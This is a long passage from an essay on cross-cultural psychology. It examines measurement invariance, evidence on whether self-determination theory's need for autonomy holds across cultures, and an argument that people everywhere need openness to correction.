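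- *Configural invariance* means that the same items reflect the same trait in every country. The model must fit acceptably everywhere, and each item should have a reasonable standardised loading, for example above 0.3 or 0.4. This level alone doesn't justify comparing anything.
- *Metric invariance* means that the loadings are also equal. Researchers can then compare slopes.
- *Scalar invariance* means that the starting levels are equal as well. Researchers can then compare averages.

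Some researchers also test whether the amount of error is equal in both cultures, but most don't, because comparing the underlying traits doesn't require equal error.

Researchers used to use a chi-square test to decide whether a level of invariance held, but with large samples the test tends to reject invariance over trivial differences. Now they mostly look at changes in measures of fit. The most common is the comparative fit index (CFI), where higher is better and 1 is the maximum. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* gives the cut-offs that Fang Fang Chen derived from simulations. In samples above 300, metric invariance fails if CFI changes by more than 0.01 and at least one of two measures of misfit also changes too much, which means by more than 0.015 for the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) or 0.03 for the standardised root mean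 square residual (SRMR). For scalar invariance, the SRMR limit drops to 0.01.

These numbers are conventions, and *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes*, which applies them to a questionnaire about five-year-olds' teeth, notes that there is no consensus on the best measures or cut-offs. A scale passes if its CFI changes by 0.009 and fails if it changes by 0.011, but a researcher can't tell from either figure how inaccurate her slopes would be.

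*Children's social connections, internet usage and mental health during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a survey of children in the Global South, shows why the levels of invariance matter in practice. Children in Kenya and Uganda had extremely high scores on a scale of suicidal thoughts and behaviour because many of them said yes to all four items. The researchers took this as a sign that averages weren't comparable. They correctly pointed out that metric invariance, if it held, would still let them put all the countries into one regression to study what goes along with poor mental health. But high scores alone don't show that a scale works differently, because the children in Kenya and Uganda may really have been in a worse state.

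### Why the same question gets different answers

Translation is the most obvious problem. For *The Portuguese Validation of the Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale*, two Portuguese researchers worked with a native English speaker to translate the items, and a professional translated them back into English. The team compared the two English versions, discussed every discrepancy until they agreed, and tested the translation on a small group of students. This process catches mistakes, but it can miss differences in connotation. For example, "I have to" might come back as "I have to" even if the phrase sounds resentful in one language and dutiful in the other.

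Interviews can catch some problems that back-translation misses. While developing the questions for the Global Flourishing Study, a survey of more than 200,000 people in 22 countries and Hong Kong, researchers interviewed people about how they understood them. *Coordinated outcome-wide analytic methodology for multi-wave analyses of the global flourishing study* (Padgett, Felton and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in different countries understood some questions differently, even though the translators had followed a careful procedure of review and testing.

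People can also understand a question in the same way but use the answer scale differently. Modest people rate themselves lower, which changes τ. Others prefer the middle of the scale, so big differences between them produce small differences in their answers, which lowers λ. Such habits can be worse for the invariance claim when they vary between people *within* a country than when they vary between countries. Somebody who tends to agree with any statement will score high on both autonomy and life satisfaction if all the items are worded positively. If every country has some people like this, researchers will find a link between the two in every country, and the loadings may be equal. Adding items that describe frustration helps, because these respondents will agree with those too.

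In *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, Heine, Lehman and colleagues investigated another problem, the *reference-group effect*, in which people rate themselves by comparison with those around them. If men average 5'8" in one country and 6'0" in another, a man of 5'9" in the first may feel tall while a man of 5'11" in the second feels short. Likewise, a Japanese student who strongly agrees that she is independent may mean that she is independent compared with other Japanese students.

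Theorists think of North Americans as individualistic and East Asians as collectivistic, but Heine and his colleagues noted that only 42 of 76 published questionnaire comparisons of the two groups came out that way, which is no better than chance. Yet when 14 academics who specialised in Japan looked at the items of one popular questionnaire, most of them expected the usual difference on every item.

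The researchers then gave the questionnaire to 27 Canadians who had taught English in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada. When participants were not told whom to compare themselves with, the Canadians scored higher than the Japanese on independence but no lower on interdependence. When both groups compared themselves with people from the other country, the Canadians scored clearly higher on independence and the Japanese scored clearly higher on interdependence.

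One explanation is that the participants were repeating stereotypes about each other's countries. To rule this out, the researchers looked at the answers of about 1,700 people, most of them students, who had taken the questionnaire without any mention of a comparison. Canadians of European descent were more independent and less interdependent than Canadians of Asian descent, as theorists would expect, but Canadians as a whole scored higher than Japanese people on both traits. It would be strange for culture to matter more within Canada than between Canada and Japan, unless people in the same country were judging themselves by a similar standard. The differences within countries were small, though. The researchers found the same pattern when they compared Japanese students who had spent time in the West with those who hadn't, but people who go abroad may be more independent to begin with.

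Singaporean Chinese people were more likely than Americans to say they valued "choosing own goals", while Americans were more likely than Chinese people to value humility. One suggested explanation is that people value what they lack. If so, a survey of how highly people value choice could rank countries in the reverse order of how much choice people there have.

Kusano and Jami (2025) doubt that the reference-group effect is much of a problem. In *What's Wrong With the Reference Group Effect in Cross-Cultural Research?*, they used two large international surveys to compare people's ratings of their own social and economic status with national wealth. People in richer countries rated themselves higher, and the relationship was strong. If people judged themselves only against their compatriots, their ratings shouldn't rise with national wealth.

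This refutes the idea that people compare themselves only with their neighbours, which Heine and his colleagues never claimed. They said explicitly that people's answers also reflect introspection. People can also judge how their income compares with incomes abroad more easily than how their autonomy compares, because most have seen foreign houses and cars on television, while a sense of volition isn't visible. So comparison with neighbours could have a weak effect on answers about wealth and a strong effect on answers about autonomy.

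Heine and his colleagues think that the reference-group effect distorts comparisons of averages between countries but not comparisons between people in the same country. That helps the invariance claim, but comparing the size of slopes could still mislead. One theory they cite is that people stretch the answer scale to cover the range they expect to see. In a society where some people run their own lives and others have no say, each point on the scale would then represent a large difference in autonomy. The loading would be lower, and autonomy would look more important than it is.

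### Does a failed test matter?

Full invariance across many countries is rare, so researchers have to decide what to do when a scale lacks it. The political scientist Christian Welzel thinks they often shouldn't worry. In *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), he complained that scholars throw out useful measures because the items don't cohere, even when the measures are strongly linked to what they should predict.

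Welzel and three colleagues developed the argument in *Non-Invariance?* (2023, first published online in 2021), showing that the tests can fail for purely arithmetical reasons. Suppose nearly everyone in Sweden gives the highest possible answer to two questions about personal freedom. The answers then hardly vary, so they can't correlate as strongly as they do in a country where people are spread across the scale. The loadings will differ even if Swedes understand the questions exactly as everyone else does. Welzel and his colleagues concluded that a failed test doesn't establish a difference in meaning, and that it doesn't affect how a measure relates to other variables.

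Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues replied in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022), disputing the argument about correlations between items and objecting to how Welzel's team thinks about values. In the model above, the trait causes the answers. Welzel's team treats a value scale more as an index whose parts add up to the thing measured, as income, education and occupation add up to social status. The parts of an index needn't correlate, so a test of whether they do is irrelevant. Meuleman's team argued that Welzel's had given too little reason to think of values this way and had ignored how hard it is to validate such an index.

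They also objected to relying on links with other variables, because comparing those links across countries already assumes that the measure is comparable. In *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, Fischer, Poortinga and colleagues agreed with Welzel that researchers can misuse the standard test. But they used simulations and World Values Survey data to show that a relationship can fit the theory and still be biased. Welzel and two colleagues answered both groups in *Against the Mainstream*, where they offered a mathematical proof that differences in averages on closed scales cause measures to fail the test.

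Both sides have a point, but Meuleman's side is more convincing about what people need. Suppose researchers defend an autonomy scale in Japan by showing that it predicts well-being there, as SDT says it should. They can't also use that correlation as evidence that Japanese people need autonomy, because they would have rejected the scale if the correlation had come out differently. They would need to check the scale some other way, such as by testing whether people who score high are more willing to turn down a request they dislike. Autonomy also doesn't look like an index. A feeling of endorsing what one does is supposed to underlie all the answers, so the answers should correlate.

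Welzel is right, though, that failing the test does not prove a difference in meaning. When a measure fails, one option is to test for *partial invariance*, which requires only some of the items to behave the same way across countries. Two items may be enough. Leitgöb and colleagues report that a few studies found this inadequate, but that more recent simulations found it works under various conditions.

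Under *approximate invariance*, researchers allow small differences in every item. For instance, they might assume that the differences between countries' loadings average zero and have a variance of 0.01, so about 95% of them are smaller than 0.2. This works well when many small differences cancel out. It works badly when one country's loading is very different, because the method pulls that loading towards the average and distorts the others. *Alignment* is designed for cases where most loadings and starting levels are the same and a few are very different. Researchers use it to find the set of averages that leaves as few differences as possible. None of these methods can make a scale comparable across cultures if people understand it differently.

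### What the tests have found

Chen and a large team developed the needs scale that includes the "I have to" item in four countries at the same time: Belgium, the United States, China and Peru. The scale performed well in each country and in an analysis of all four together. This is a better start than writing a scale in one country and then using it elsewhere. Olafsen, Halvari and Frølund (2021) adapted the scale for the workplace in *The Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Need Frustration at Work Scale* and found partial invariance across three Norwegian samples and one English sample.

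However, Norwegian and English workers are not very different, and many of the other studies are of students. Zayed, Omara and colleagues (2021), in *Psychometric properties of the Arabic version*, tested the scale on 1,082 undergraduates in five Arab countries, with an average age of 20. The items also vary in how strongly they relate to what they are meant to measure. Among the music students in *Context Matters*, standardised loadings ranged from 0.57 to 0.88 for the satisfaction items but went as low as 0.30 for the frustration items. This matters because the claim that people *need* autonomy depends on what happens when it is frustrated.

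For well-being, the evidence covers far more countries. *Life satisfaction around the world* used alignment to test a five-item scale of life satisfaction in 72 national groups from 65 countries. Depending on the item, the loading was invariant in 55 to 69 of the groups, but the starting level was invariant in only 38 to 47. This result is very helpful to universalists, because slopes depend on the loadings. However, only 37 groups had invariant loadings on all five items.

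The Global Flourishing Study's main index has 12 items, two each on happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. *Composite Flourishing* ranks countries by their average score on the ten non-financial items. Indonesia comes first with 8.47 out of 10 and Japan last with 5.91. The ranking is valid only if scalar invariance holds, meaning that people who are flourishing equally would give the same scores on average in every country. Japanese modesty could account for some of the gap.

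*Evaluating measurement (non)-invariance of the Secure Flourishing Index* tested the index on 124,993 people from the survey's second wave. Padgett and colleagues summarise the findings as evidence of partial metric and partial scalar invariance. Every country differed from the others on at least one item, with no clear pattern. Physical health was a better indicator of flourishing in older people, and mental health was a better indicator in younger people. Welzel's argument might have some force for an index like this, because money and friendship can both be parts of a good life without being correlated.

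Most of the differences were in the amount of measurement error. The items were least consistent with each other in Nigeria, where the index had a reliability of 0.75, and most consistent in Japan, at 0.94. If flourishing had a true correlation of 0.4 with a perfectly measured variable, researchers would see a correlation of about 0.35 in Nigeria and 0.39 in Japan. This gap is small, so a much larger difference between two countries would probably need another explanation.

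Nearly everything else in the study was measured with a single question, and researchers can't test the invariance of a single question because there is nothing to compare it with. Padgett and colleagues therefore recommend analysing each country separately and then averaging the results. Their example is sense of mastery, which is close to agency. Researchers can then find out whether people with a weaker sense of mastery tend to be worse off about a year later in Kenya, in Japan and in Sweden. If the association turned out to be twice as strong in Sweden, they couldn't tell whether mastery matters more for Swedes or the question works differently in Swedish.

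## Does a lack of autonomy harm people everywhere?

Self-determination theory (SDT) claims that people need autonomy, and psychologists have tested this claim in many countries. In nearly all of them, people who endorse what they do tend to be happier than people who feel pushed into it. It is less clear whether a lack of autonomy causes the unhappiness, and researchers disagree about where autonomy matters most.

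### From pressure to endorsement

Self-determination theorists also define their other two needs by how people experience their lives. Competence is a sense of mastery, and relatedness is a sense of belonging and being cared about. A need can go unsatisfied, or someone can actively frustrate it. The pharmacist's need for autonomy goes unsatisfied if her work rarely feels like her own, and her father frustrates it if he threatens to disown her for leaving. Vite, Patall and Chen (2024), in *Relationships Between Experiences of Autonomy and Well(Ill)‑Being for K‑12 Youth*, explain that low satisfaction may only mean missing out on good things, whereas frustration can do harm. Evidence about frustration is therefore especially relevant to the invariance claim, which says that people who lack a capacity function badly.

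People can do the same thing for reasons that are more or less their own. Theorists arrange these reasons on a continuum, from least to most autonomous:

- *External regulation*: she does it to get a reward or avoid a punishment.
- *Introjected regulation*: she puts the pressure on herself, for example by feeling guilty when she doesn't do it.
- *Identified regulation*: she thinks it is worth doing.
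- *Integrated regulation*: it fits with who she is.
- *Intrinsic motivation*: she enjoys it or finds it interesting.

Researchers often combine people's ratings of their reasons into a *relative autonomy index*. A common version leaves out integrated regulation:

index = 2 × intrinsic + identified − introjected − 2 × external

If people rate each reason from 1 to 5, the index runs from −12 to 12. Suppose the pharmacist visits her grandmother every Sunday because she thinks a granddaughter should, although she doesn't much enjoy it. Her brother goes too, mainly because their father would be furious if he didn't. Her friend has moved into her own flat, largely because people at work make fun of adults who live with their parents.

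| | Intrinsic | Identified | Introjected | External | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pharmacist visits her grandmother | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 + 5 − 2 − 2 = 5 |
| Her brother visits their grandmother | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 + 2 − 4 − 10 = −8 |
| Her friend moves out | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 + 2 − 4 − 8 = −4 |

The dutiful visit scores highest, and the friend's move towards independence gets a negative score. This is what theorists mean when they say that autonomy isn't individualism.

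However, the index subtracts points for pressure even when the person also endorses what she does, and this weakness matters most in the cultures under dispute. Participants with a Confucian background in Buchtel's research often wanted to do what they had to do. Someone like that might rate intrinsic reasons 4 and identified reasons 5, but also rate avoiding guilt 4 and avoiding upsetting her family 4. Her index would be only 1, which suggests little autonomy, although she may be very autonomous by SDT's own definition.

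Good evidence still suggests that the order of the reasons is roughly right. *Variations in Need Supports in Education* (Ryan, Jang and colleagues, 2025) describes a meta-analysis by Howard and colleagues, which statistically combined results from 344 samples of students. The more autonomous the students' reasons for studying, the better they generally did and felt. Students who studied out of guilt persisted somewhat more but had worse well-being. Studying for rewards or to avoid punishment was not reliably linked to performance or persistence, but it was linked to ill-being. None of these findings differed clearly by country. It seems that students can do fairly well at school without much autonomy but tend to feel worse.

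### Universality without uniformity

Ryan and colleagues call their position on culture "universality without uniformity". They think everyone benefits from having the three needs satisfied, but that the size of the benefit and what it takes to satisfy a need both vary. This makes autonomy something like a functional universal in Norenzayan and Heine's sense.

For example, a 2019 study compared students in Ghana and the United States. In both countries, students whose parents tried to see things from their point of view had more intrinsic motivation and felt more competent. Students whose parents let them make their own decisions did better in the United States, but not in Ghana. Perhaps what matters to Ghanaian teenagers is that their parents listen to them before deciding.

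People can also interpret the same behaviour differently. In one study, Belgian adolescents thought parents who made their children feel guilty about schoolwork were as controlling and harmful as parents who pressured them openly. Chinese adolescents judged the guilt-inducing parents less harshly, though they too thought best of parents who supported autonomy. In another study, Chinese ten- and eleven-year-olds found some teacher behaviours less controlling and hurtful than American children did. But in both countries, children who felt controlled and hurt were less motivated.

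This position is more plausible than the view that autonomy matters equally everywhere, but it rules out less. If parents in China put pressure on their children and the children are fine, a theorist can say that the children didn't experience it as pressure. The position does rule out some results, because Ryan and colleagues say it is "very unlikely that anyone suffers from need support". The Indian professionals who did less work when Tripathi's team told them "It's your choice!" look like a counterexample. A self-determination theorist could reply that leaving people to their own devices isn't the same as supporting their autonomy. That may be right, but theorists need to say what counts as support before they find out who benefited.

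### How strong is the link?

Chirkov's four-country study tested the theory directly. Participants gave their reasons for following various cultural practices, some more individualistic and some more collectivistic, and those with more autonomous reasons had better well-being in every country. People in all four countries had also internalized egalitarian practices more readily than hierarchical ones, which suggests that some cultures may make autonomy harder to achieve than others.

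In 2015, Beiwen Chen's team, which developed the needs scale with the "I have to" item, studied whether autonomy benefits even people who don't want it. The 1,051 participants came from Belgium, China, Peru and the United States, and their average age was 20. According to Vite and colleagues, autonomy was associated with well-being in every country, and the link was no weaker among people who didn't value or want autonomy much. This is some of the best evidence for universalists, because it separates whether people function better with autonomy from whether they endorse it. But few students in such a sample will have rejected autonomy altogether, and the result comes from a single team.

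Larger comparisons had similar results. Church and colleagues (2013) studied students in eight countries, including Mexico, Malaysia and Japan, and found no significant difference between countries in how strongly autonomy was related to well-being. Yu and colleagues (2018) combined 36 samples from the United States and East Asia, most of them of people over 17, and also found no significant difference between the two regions.

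In their own meta-analysis of 90 reports on schoolchildren, Vite and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.37 between autonomy satisfaction and well-being. Roughly, a child with above-average autonomy has a 62% chance of above-average well-being, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. That is a substantial link by the standards of psychology, but plenty of children with little autonomy are happier than average. The real link may also be weaker, because Vite and colleagues found signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished.

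In *Disentangling Autonomy-Supportive and Psychologically Controlling Parenting*, Bradshaw, Duineveld and colleagues gathered 238 studies with more than 126,000 participants. They defined autonomy support as considering the child's point of view, explaining rules and involving the child in decisions suitable for their age. Children whose parents did this more tended to have higher well-being, with a correlation of 0.30. The correlation did not vary significantly with region, individualism or how much a culture emphasises deference to authority.

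This result is less global than it sounds. Only 46 of the studies contributed to the figure of 0.30. Almost half of the 238 studies came from North America and another quarter from Western Europe. Bradshaw and colleagues left out Africa, South America and Oceania because each had fewer than five relevant studies. With so few studies outside the West, they could easily have missed a real difference.

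Slemp, Field and colleagues (2024) used much more data in *Interpersonal Supports for Basic Psychological Needs*, from 881 samples and 443,556 people at work, in school, in sport and elsewhere. After they corrected for measurement error, autonomy support correlated with feeling autonomous (0.57) and with having autonomous motives (0.44), but hardly at all with controlled motives (0.01). People whose boss supports their autonomy seem to have more reasons of their own for working, but to feel about as much pressure as everybody else.

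The largest study covers the most cultures but provides the least evidence about autonomy in particular. King, Haw and Wang (2024), in *Need-support facilitates well-being across cultural, economic, and political contexts*, used data on 535,512 fifteen-year-olds in 70 countries from PISA, an international survey of students. They sorted the countries into eight cultural groups and estimated how much more satisfied with life students were when their teachers were more supportive. For each additional standard deviation of support, the difference in life satisfaction ranged from 0.14 standard deviations in Eastern Europe to 0.23 in Africa and the Middle East. King and colleagues describe the Eastern European link as non-significant, but it is more than four times its standard error, so this is probably a mistake. The link was about the same in authoritarian countries (0.17) as in full democracies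 (0.16).

However, they measured support with only three questions, all about language teachers. Only one concerned autonomy, asking whether the teacher listened to the student's view on how to do things. The others asked whether the teacher made the student feel confident and whether the student felt understood. Answers to the autonomy question correlated with life satisfaction at 0.13, and answers to the other two at 0.13 and 0.15. Students may have been saying how much they liked their teacher. The study is good evidence that happier students tend to have kinder and more encouraging teachers in most of the world, but it can't show that autonomy matters separately from the other two needs.

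### Where does autonomy matter most?

Almost all of these researchers found that autonomy and well-being go together. They disagree about whether the link is stronger in individualistic or in collectivistic countries:

| Researchers | Link | Where it was stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Autonomy and well-being, mostly adults | No significant difference between the United States and East Asia |
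| Vite and colleagues | Autonomy and well-being, schoolchildren | East Asia (0.45, against 0.27 in the United States and Canada) |
| Vite and colleagues | Autonomy and ill-being, schoolchildren | The United States and Canada (−0.40, against −0.26 in East Asia) |
| Bradshaw and colleagues | Parents' autonomy support and children's well-being | No significant difference |
| Slemp and colleagues | Autonomy support and autonomous motives | Less individualistic countries |
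| Oishi and colleagues (1999) | Freedom and life satisfaction, 39 countries | More individualistic countries |
| Li and colleagues (2025) | Autonomy and well-being, without SDT's measures | More individualistic countries |

Psychologists have proposed hypotheses that could explain either result. On the *cultural matching* hypothesis, a need matters more where the culture emphasises it, so autonomy should matter most to Americans. On the *compensatory* hypothesis, a need matters more where people seldom get to satisfy it, much as food matters more to hungry people. Vite and colleagues think their well-being result supports the compensatory hypothesis. But their ill-being result surprised them, and they speculated that it had something to do with the growing emphasis in the United States on treating teenagers' mental illness.

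Individualism may not explain the ill-being result. The correlations in Northern, Southern and Western Europe were between −0.20 and −0.23, closer to East Asia's than to North America's. When Vite and colleagues used countries' individualism scores instead of regions, they found no significant difference. Only seven of the studies came from the United States and Canada, so a few unusual ones could have had a big effect on the North American correlation.

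Much of the remaining disagreement may come from differences in measurement. The two teams that found a stronger link in individualistic countries did not use SDT's idea of autonomy, and Oishi's team studied people's experience of freedom. Perhaps freedom to choose matters more where people expect to have it, while endorsing what one does matters at least as much elsewhere. Both sides would then be partly right. This is only a guess based on a handful of studies, and Vite and colleagues could not test it because every study of children they found used a measure in line with SDT.

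Age could matter too. Only 6 of the 27 studies Yu's team used were about schoolchildren, and Vite and colleagues suggest that culture may influence people more while they are growing up. "East Asia" is also a misleading label here, because 73% of the Asian research in their meta-analysis came from China.

Another possible explanation is arithmetical. A correlation depends on how much people differ in autonomy, as well as on how much good autonomy does them. Suppose that well-being rises by 0.4 points for each extra point of autonomy in both China and Canada, and that everything else that affects well-being has a standard deviation of 1 point. If autonomy has a standard deviation of 1.26 points in China and 0.7 in Canada, the correlations will be 0.45 and 0.27, the figures that Vite and colleagues found for the two regions. Such a large gap between the standard deviations would be surprising,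 so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But even a smaller gap could make autonomy look more important in one country than in another when it isn't. Questionnaires that work differently in different countries can have the same effect.

For now, universalists can be much more confident that the link is positive than that it is stronger in any particular region.

### Is it the lack of autonomy that does the harm?

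Most of this evidence is about autonomy and feeling good, and there is less on autonomy frustration. Vite and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.34 between autonomy frustration and ill-being, but they had only 17 studies, too few to compare cultures.

Bradshaw and colleagues also found, in 171 of their studies, that children whose parents were psychologically controlling had more depression, anxiety or negative feelings, with a correlation of 0.26. Again, region and culture made no significant difference. But psychological control includes threats, harsh punishment and withdrawing love. Even a critic who thinks autonomy is a Western ideal would expect children to suffer if their parents withdrew love whenever they disobeyed.

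PISA data hint that the harm varies between cultures. King and colleagues found that students with more supportive teachers had fewer negative feelings, by 0.13 standard deviations in Western Europe but only 0.03 in Confucian countries. If this is right, having an unsupportive teacher is barely associated with more sadness or fear in East Asia. But the figure is too doubtful to rely on, because King and colleagues report nearly identical results for lower-middle-income countries, a different group, and one of the two sets may be a copying error.

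All of these are correlations, and cause and effect could run in either direction. Parents may find it easier to listen to a cheerful child than to a miserable one. About three quarters of the studies that Bradshaw and colleagues collected measured everything at a single point in time. They also cite a study that followed families over time, in which parents' support for autonomy predicted later gains in children's ability to regulate themselves, and vice versa. King and colleagues found that their model fitted the data less well when they reversed it so that well-being predicted support, and they took this as evidence that support improves well-being. This evidence isn't very strong, because they had no information about which came first, and they acknowledge elsewhere that happier students might simply see their teachers as more supportive.

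Experiments can provide stronger evidence. In South Korea, Cheon and colleagues randomly assigned physical education teachers to training in how to support autonomy, and the trained teachers' students became more motivated and engaged. This is useful evidence that such support has effects outside the West. But the experiment tested a way to improve lessons that were already acceptable, so it can't show what happens to people who go without autonomy for years.

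Another problem is that the same person often rates both their autonomy and their happiness, so a teenager in a bad mood may say both that her parents are controlling and that her life is terrible. This worry is more serious because Bradshaw and colleagues found that parental control was associated with ill-being when children, mothers or fathers described the parenting, but not significantly when outsiders such as teachers or trained observers did. They reply that psychological control can be subtle and hard for outsiders to notice. That is quite possible, since a disappointed look means more to a daughter than to an observer. But the same pattern would appear if unhappy families described themselves harshly.

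Many of the participants are students, but that isn't a good reason to dismiss the evidence. Bradshaw and colleagues found a stronger link between autonomy support and well-being in other samples than in college samples, so students are not inflating the result. In a 2011 study using polls from 123 countries, Louis Tay and Ed Diener found that people around the world whose needs were met tended to have higher well-being, and that autonomy was related mainly to having fewer negative feelings. Polls can include only a question or two about each need, but they reach adults who left school long ago.

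The lack of data on people with little or no schooling is a bigger gap. PISA leaves out teenagers who have dropped out of school, and countries such as North Korea and Afghanistan have not taken part. Schooling could therefore still be part of what makes autonomy important.

Supporters of the theory have also done much of the research. Richard Ryan co-wrote the 2025 review and the meta-analyses by Slemp and Bradshaw. Bradshaw's team presented early results at an SDT conference and asked researchers there for more data. This doesn't make the results wrong, and sceptics can redo the analysis because both teams have published their data. Vite and colleagues also registered their plans in advance. The shared questionnaires are a bigger worry, because researchers who all define autonomy the same way are unlikely to discover that another definition gives different results. Oishi's and Li's teams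 used other measures and got results that suit critics better. Even so, Li's team concluded that autonomy was "important to all", and Oishi's team found that freedom and life satisfaction went together in both kinds of country.

### Could any culture fail the test?

A critic could object that self-determination theorists define autonomy so broadly that every culture must need it. On this definition, a person can be autonomous while obeying her parents, following a strict religion or leaving every big decision to somebody else, as long as she endorses doing so. It is hard to imagine a society whose members reject most of what they do and are perfectly content. Saying that most of what you do feels like "I have to" is already close to a complaint, so it is unsurprising that people who say it are less happy.

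One reply is that a wide definition can still lead to false predictions, and that a few studies have gone against the theory. Zhong and colleagues (2020) found that Chinese children who felt competent and close to others had fewer symptoms of depression, but that autonomy made no significant difference. In one Australian and one New Zealand study, students with more autonomy had slightly *more* negative feelings, with correlations of 0.13 and 0.07. But the average correlation between autonomy and ill-being in East Asia was −0.26, as SDT predicts. If most Chinese studies had instead found what Zhong's did, they would have been strong evidence against the theory.

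So the claim is not true by definition, but the usual test of it is too easy to pass. People who feel good about one part of their lives tend to feel good about other parts, so almost any pleasant experience will correlate positively with well-being in almost any country. Outcomes other than feelings would be a harder test, and the results for them are weaker. In King and colleagues' data, students with more supportive teachers read better in seven of the eight cultural groups, but only by 0.03 to 0.12 standard deviations. In the eighth, East-Central Europe, they read no better. Slemp and colleagues likewise found strong links between support and well-being, but small to moderate ones between support and performance.

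The wide definition also limits the conclusions we can draw. Because theorists distinguish autonomy from choosing for yourself, as in their reply to Iyengar and Lepper's puzzle experiment, Vite and colleagues excluded studies that measured only how much choice children had. This is reasonable, but it means that evidence for a universal need for autonomy is not evidence that people everywhere need to make their own choices. And if autonomy is compatible with more ways of life, we can criticise fewer of them for failing to meet people's need for it.

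### Autonomy without agency

Universalists have a fairly strong case that, in every well-studied culture, people who endorse what they do tend to feel better. They have a weaker case that a lack of autonomy causes suffering, and they can't yet say whether this harm is equally serious everywhere.

These studies provide much less evidence about agency, because none of their main questionnaires measures whether people can form their own aims. The pharmacist may never have learned to form hers, but she will get a high score for autonomy if she is glad to do what her parents want. Both self-determination theorists and critics of universalism would then expect her to be doing well.

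The result from Ghana is closer to the question because it concerns children who make their own decisions. It supports the critics, but it concerns school performance rather than well-being. Children who make few of their own decisions may also still be able to make them. SDT's need for competence is also related to agency, since people who never feel effective will find it hard to act on any aim. That might explain why competence mattered for the Chinese children in Zhong's study and autonomy didn't. But people can be very competent at reaching goals that others set.

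Universalists could argue that autonomy requires some agency. To endorse her career, the pharmacist must be able to ask herself whether she wants it, and perhaps nobody can do that without some ability to form aims. This seems right, but it supports only the thin kind of agency that Gewirth and Velleman also thought everyone needs. To find out whether she needs more, researchers would have to compare women who endorse their careers equally but differ in how well they can set their own aims.

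## Is openness to correction found, and needed, in every culture?

The argument that everyone needs openness to correction is simpler than the argument for autonomy, but psychologists have tested it much less. They have good evidence that people in very different societies can notice mistakes, listen to criticism and change their minds, but hardly any about how people fare when they are bad at these things.

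### Fallible people in a changing world

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People pursue their aims by acting on beliefs about the world.
2. Some of those beliefs are false, and others become false as circumstances change.
3. Somebody who acts on a false belief will usually miss her aim, unless she is lucky.
4. So anyone who pursues aims for long needs some way to detect errors and repair them.

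Suppose a family's plan for its pharmacy has a 10% chance each year of going out of date, perhaps because a supermarket opens nearby. If nobody ever revises the plan, it has only about a 35% chance of still being sound after ten years (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). If somebody always notices and fixes the problem within a year, the plan will be out of date at most about a tenth of the time. This is true whether the family wants to get rich, honour its ancestors or give to the temple.

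The English philosopher John Stuart Mill relied on a similar idea in *On Liberty* (1859). He said that people owe much of what is good in them to their ability to correct their mistakes through experience and discussion. They need discussion to interpret their experience, as when a shopkeeper loses customers and has to work out why.

The American philosopher Charles Peirce compared several ways of settling opinion in *The Fixation of Belief* (1877). People can cling to their existing beliefs, but Peirce thought this would fail because they would keep meeting others who disagreed. An institution can decide what everyone must believe, which works for longer. But no institution can control opinion on every subject, and some people will eventually hear that foreigners believe something else. Peirce preferred the scientific method, which settles questions by appealing to facts that don't depend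 on anyone's opinion.

The argument is good, but its conclusion is weaker than it looks. It covers only errors that get in the way of somebody's aims, and a farmer can be wrong about the age of the stars all his life without it hindering him. It also requires only that some way to repair errors exist, not that each person be able to repair them.

### Does each person need to be open?

Mill and Peirce both thought that a group could correct itself while many of its members stayed stubborn. Mill said that debate rarely helps the passionate debaters, and that it is the calmer people watching who learn from it. Peirce thought that letting an authority decide might be the best method for most of mankind.

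The psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber explain how this could work with the theory that reasoning evolved for arguing with other people. We mostly find arguments for our own side, but we are fairly good at judging the arguments others give us. A person thinking alone therefore tends to get stuck, while a group that argues can find the right answer. *Reasoning Serves Argumentation in Children* reviews evidence that children already have basic skills in argument and benefit from reasoning together, which suggests that adults don't owe these abilities entirely to their education.

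Most of the evidence that groups reason better than individuals came from schooled, affluent Westerners. Castelain, Girotto and colleagues ran two studies with indigenous Maya in Guatemala and found that their reasoning also improved after discussion (*Evidence for benefits of argumentation in a Mayan indigenous population*). Mercier and other colleagues reported the same improvement in Japan, where one might expect people to avoid arguing.

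People who settle questions through group discussion still need to be open to correction themselves. Discussion helps only if they can recognise a better argument than their own and act on it. A group also can't correct an error that nobody has reported. If the pharmacist hates her work, she will know before her parents do, so even if they make the family's decisions, they depend partly on her to notice problems and tell them.

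It therefore helps to divide openness to correction into four parts:

| Part | In the pharmacist's family | Can someone else do it for her? |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing error | She realises that she hates pharmacy | Only partly, because some of the signs are in her own feelings |
| Accepting correction from others | Her parents listen to an aunt who says the choice was a mistake | Yes, if someone else makes the decision |
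| Revising | The family pays for a different course | Yes, if someone else makes the decision |
| Being free to correct superiors | She can tell her parents that they were wrong | No, because others have to give her this freedom |

A person can lack the freedom to correct superiors without lacking any ability. This freedom matters because the person who notices a problem often can't fix it.

### Noticing that something has gone wrong

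In the experiment mentioned earlier, from *Divergent consequences of success and failure in Japan and North America* (Heine, Lehman and colleagues, 2001), failing at a task made Japanese students persist longer at a similar one and made North American students give up sooner.

The Japanese seem to have treated failure as a sign of where they needed to improve, but this doesn't by itself show that they were more open to correction. The North Americans must have noticed their failures too, or they wouldn't have behaved differently after them. Some may have decided to put their effort into something they were better at, which can be a sensible way to correct an aim. Their view of the task is harder to defend. Heine and colleagues found that North Americans who had failed considered the task less important, and less informative about their ability, than those who had succeeded. Among the Japanese,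 those who had failed considered it more important and more informative.

Chileans later behaved more like the Japanese in a similar experiment, so this isn't simply a difference between East and West. The difference is in what people do about failure, and everyone in these experiments seems to have been able to notice when they failed.

People in many countries also see something admirable in people who notice that they can be wrong. In *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents*, Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues (2024) asked roughly 2,650 people to imagine someone facing a difficult choice with no clear right answer. Participants compared ten characters, including a scientist, a politician, a 12-year-old and themselves, on how likely each was to do each of 19 things.

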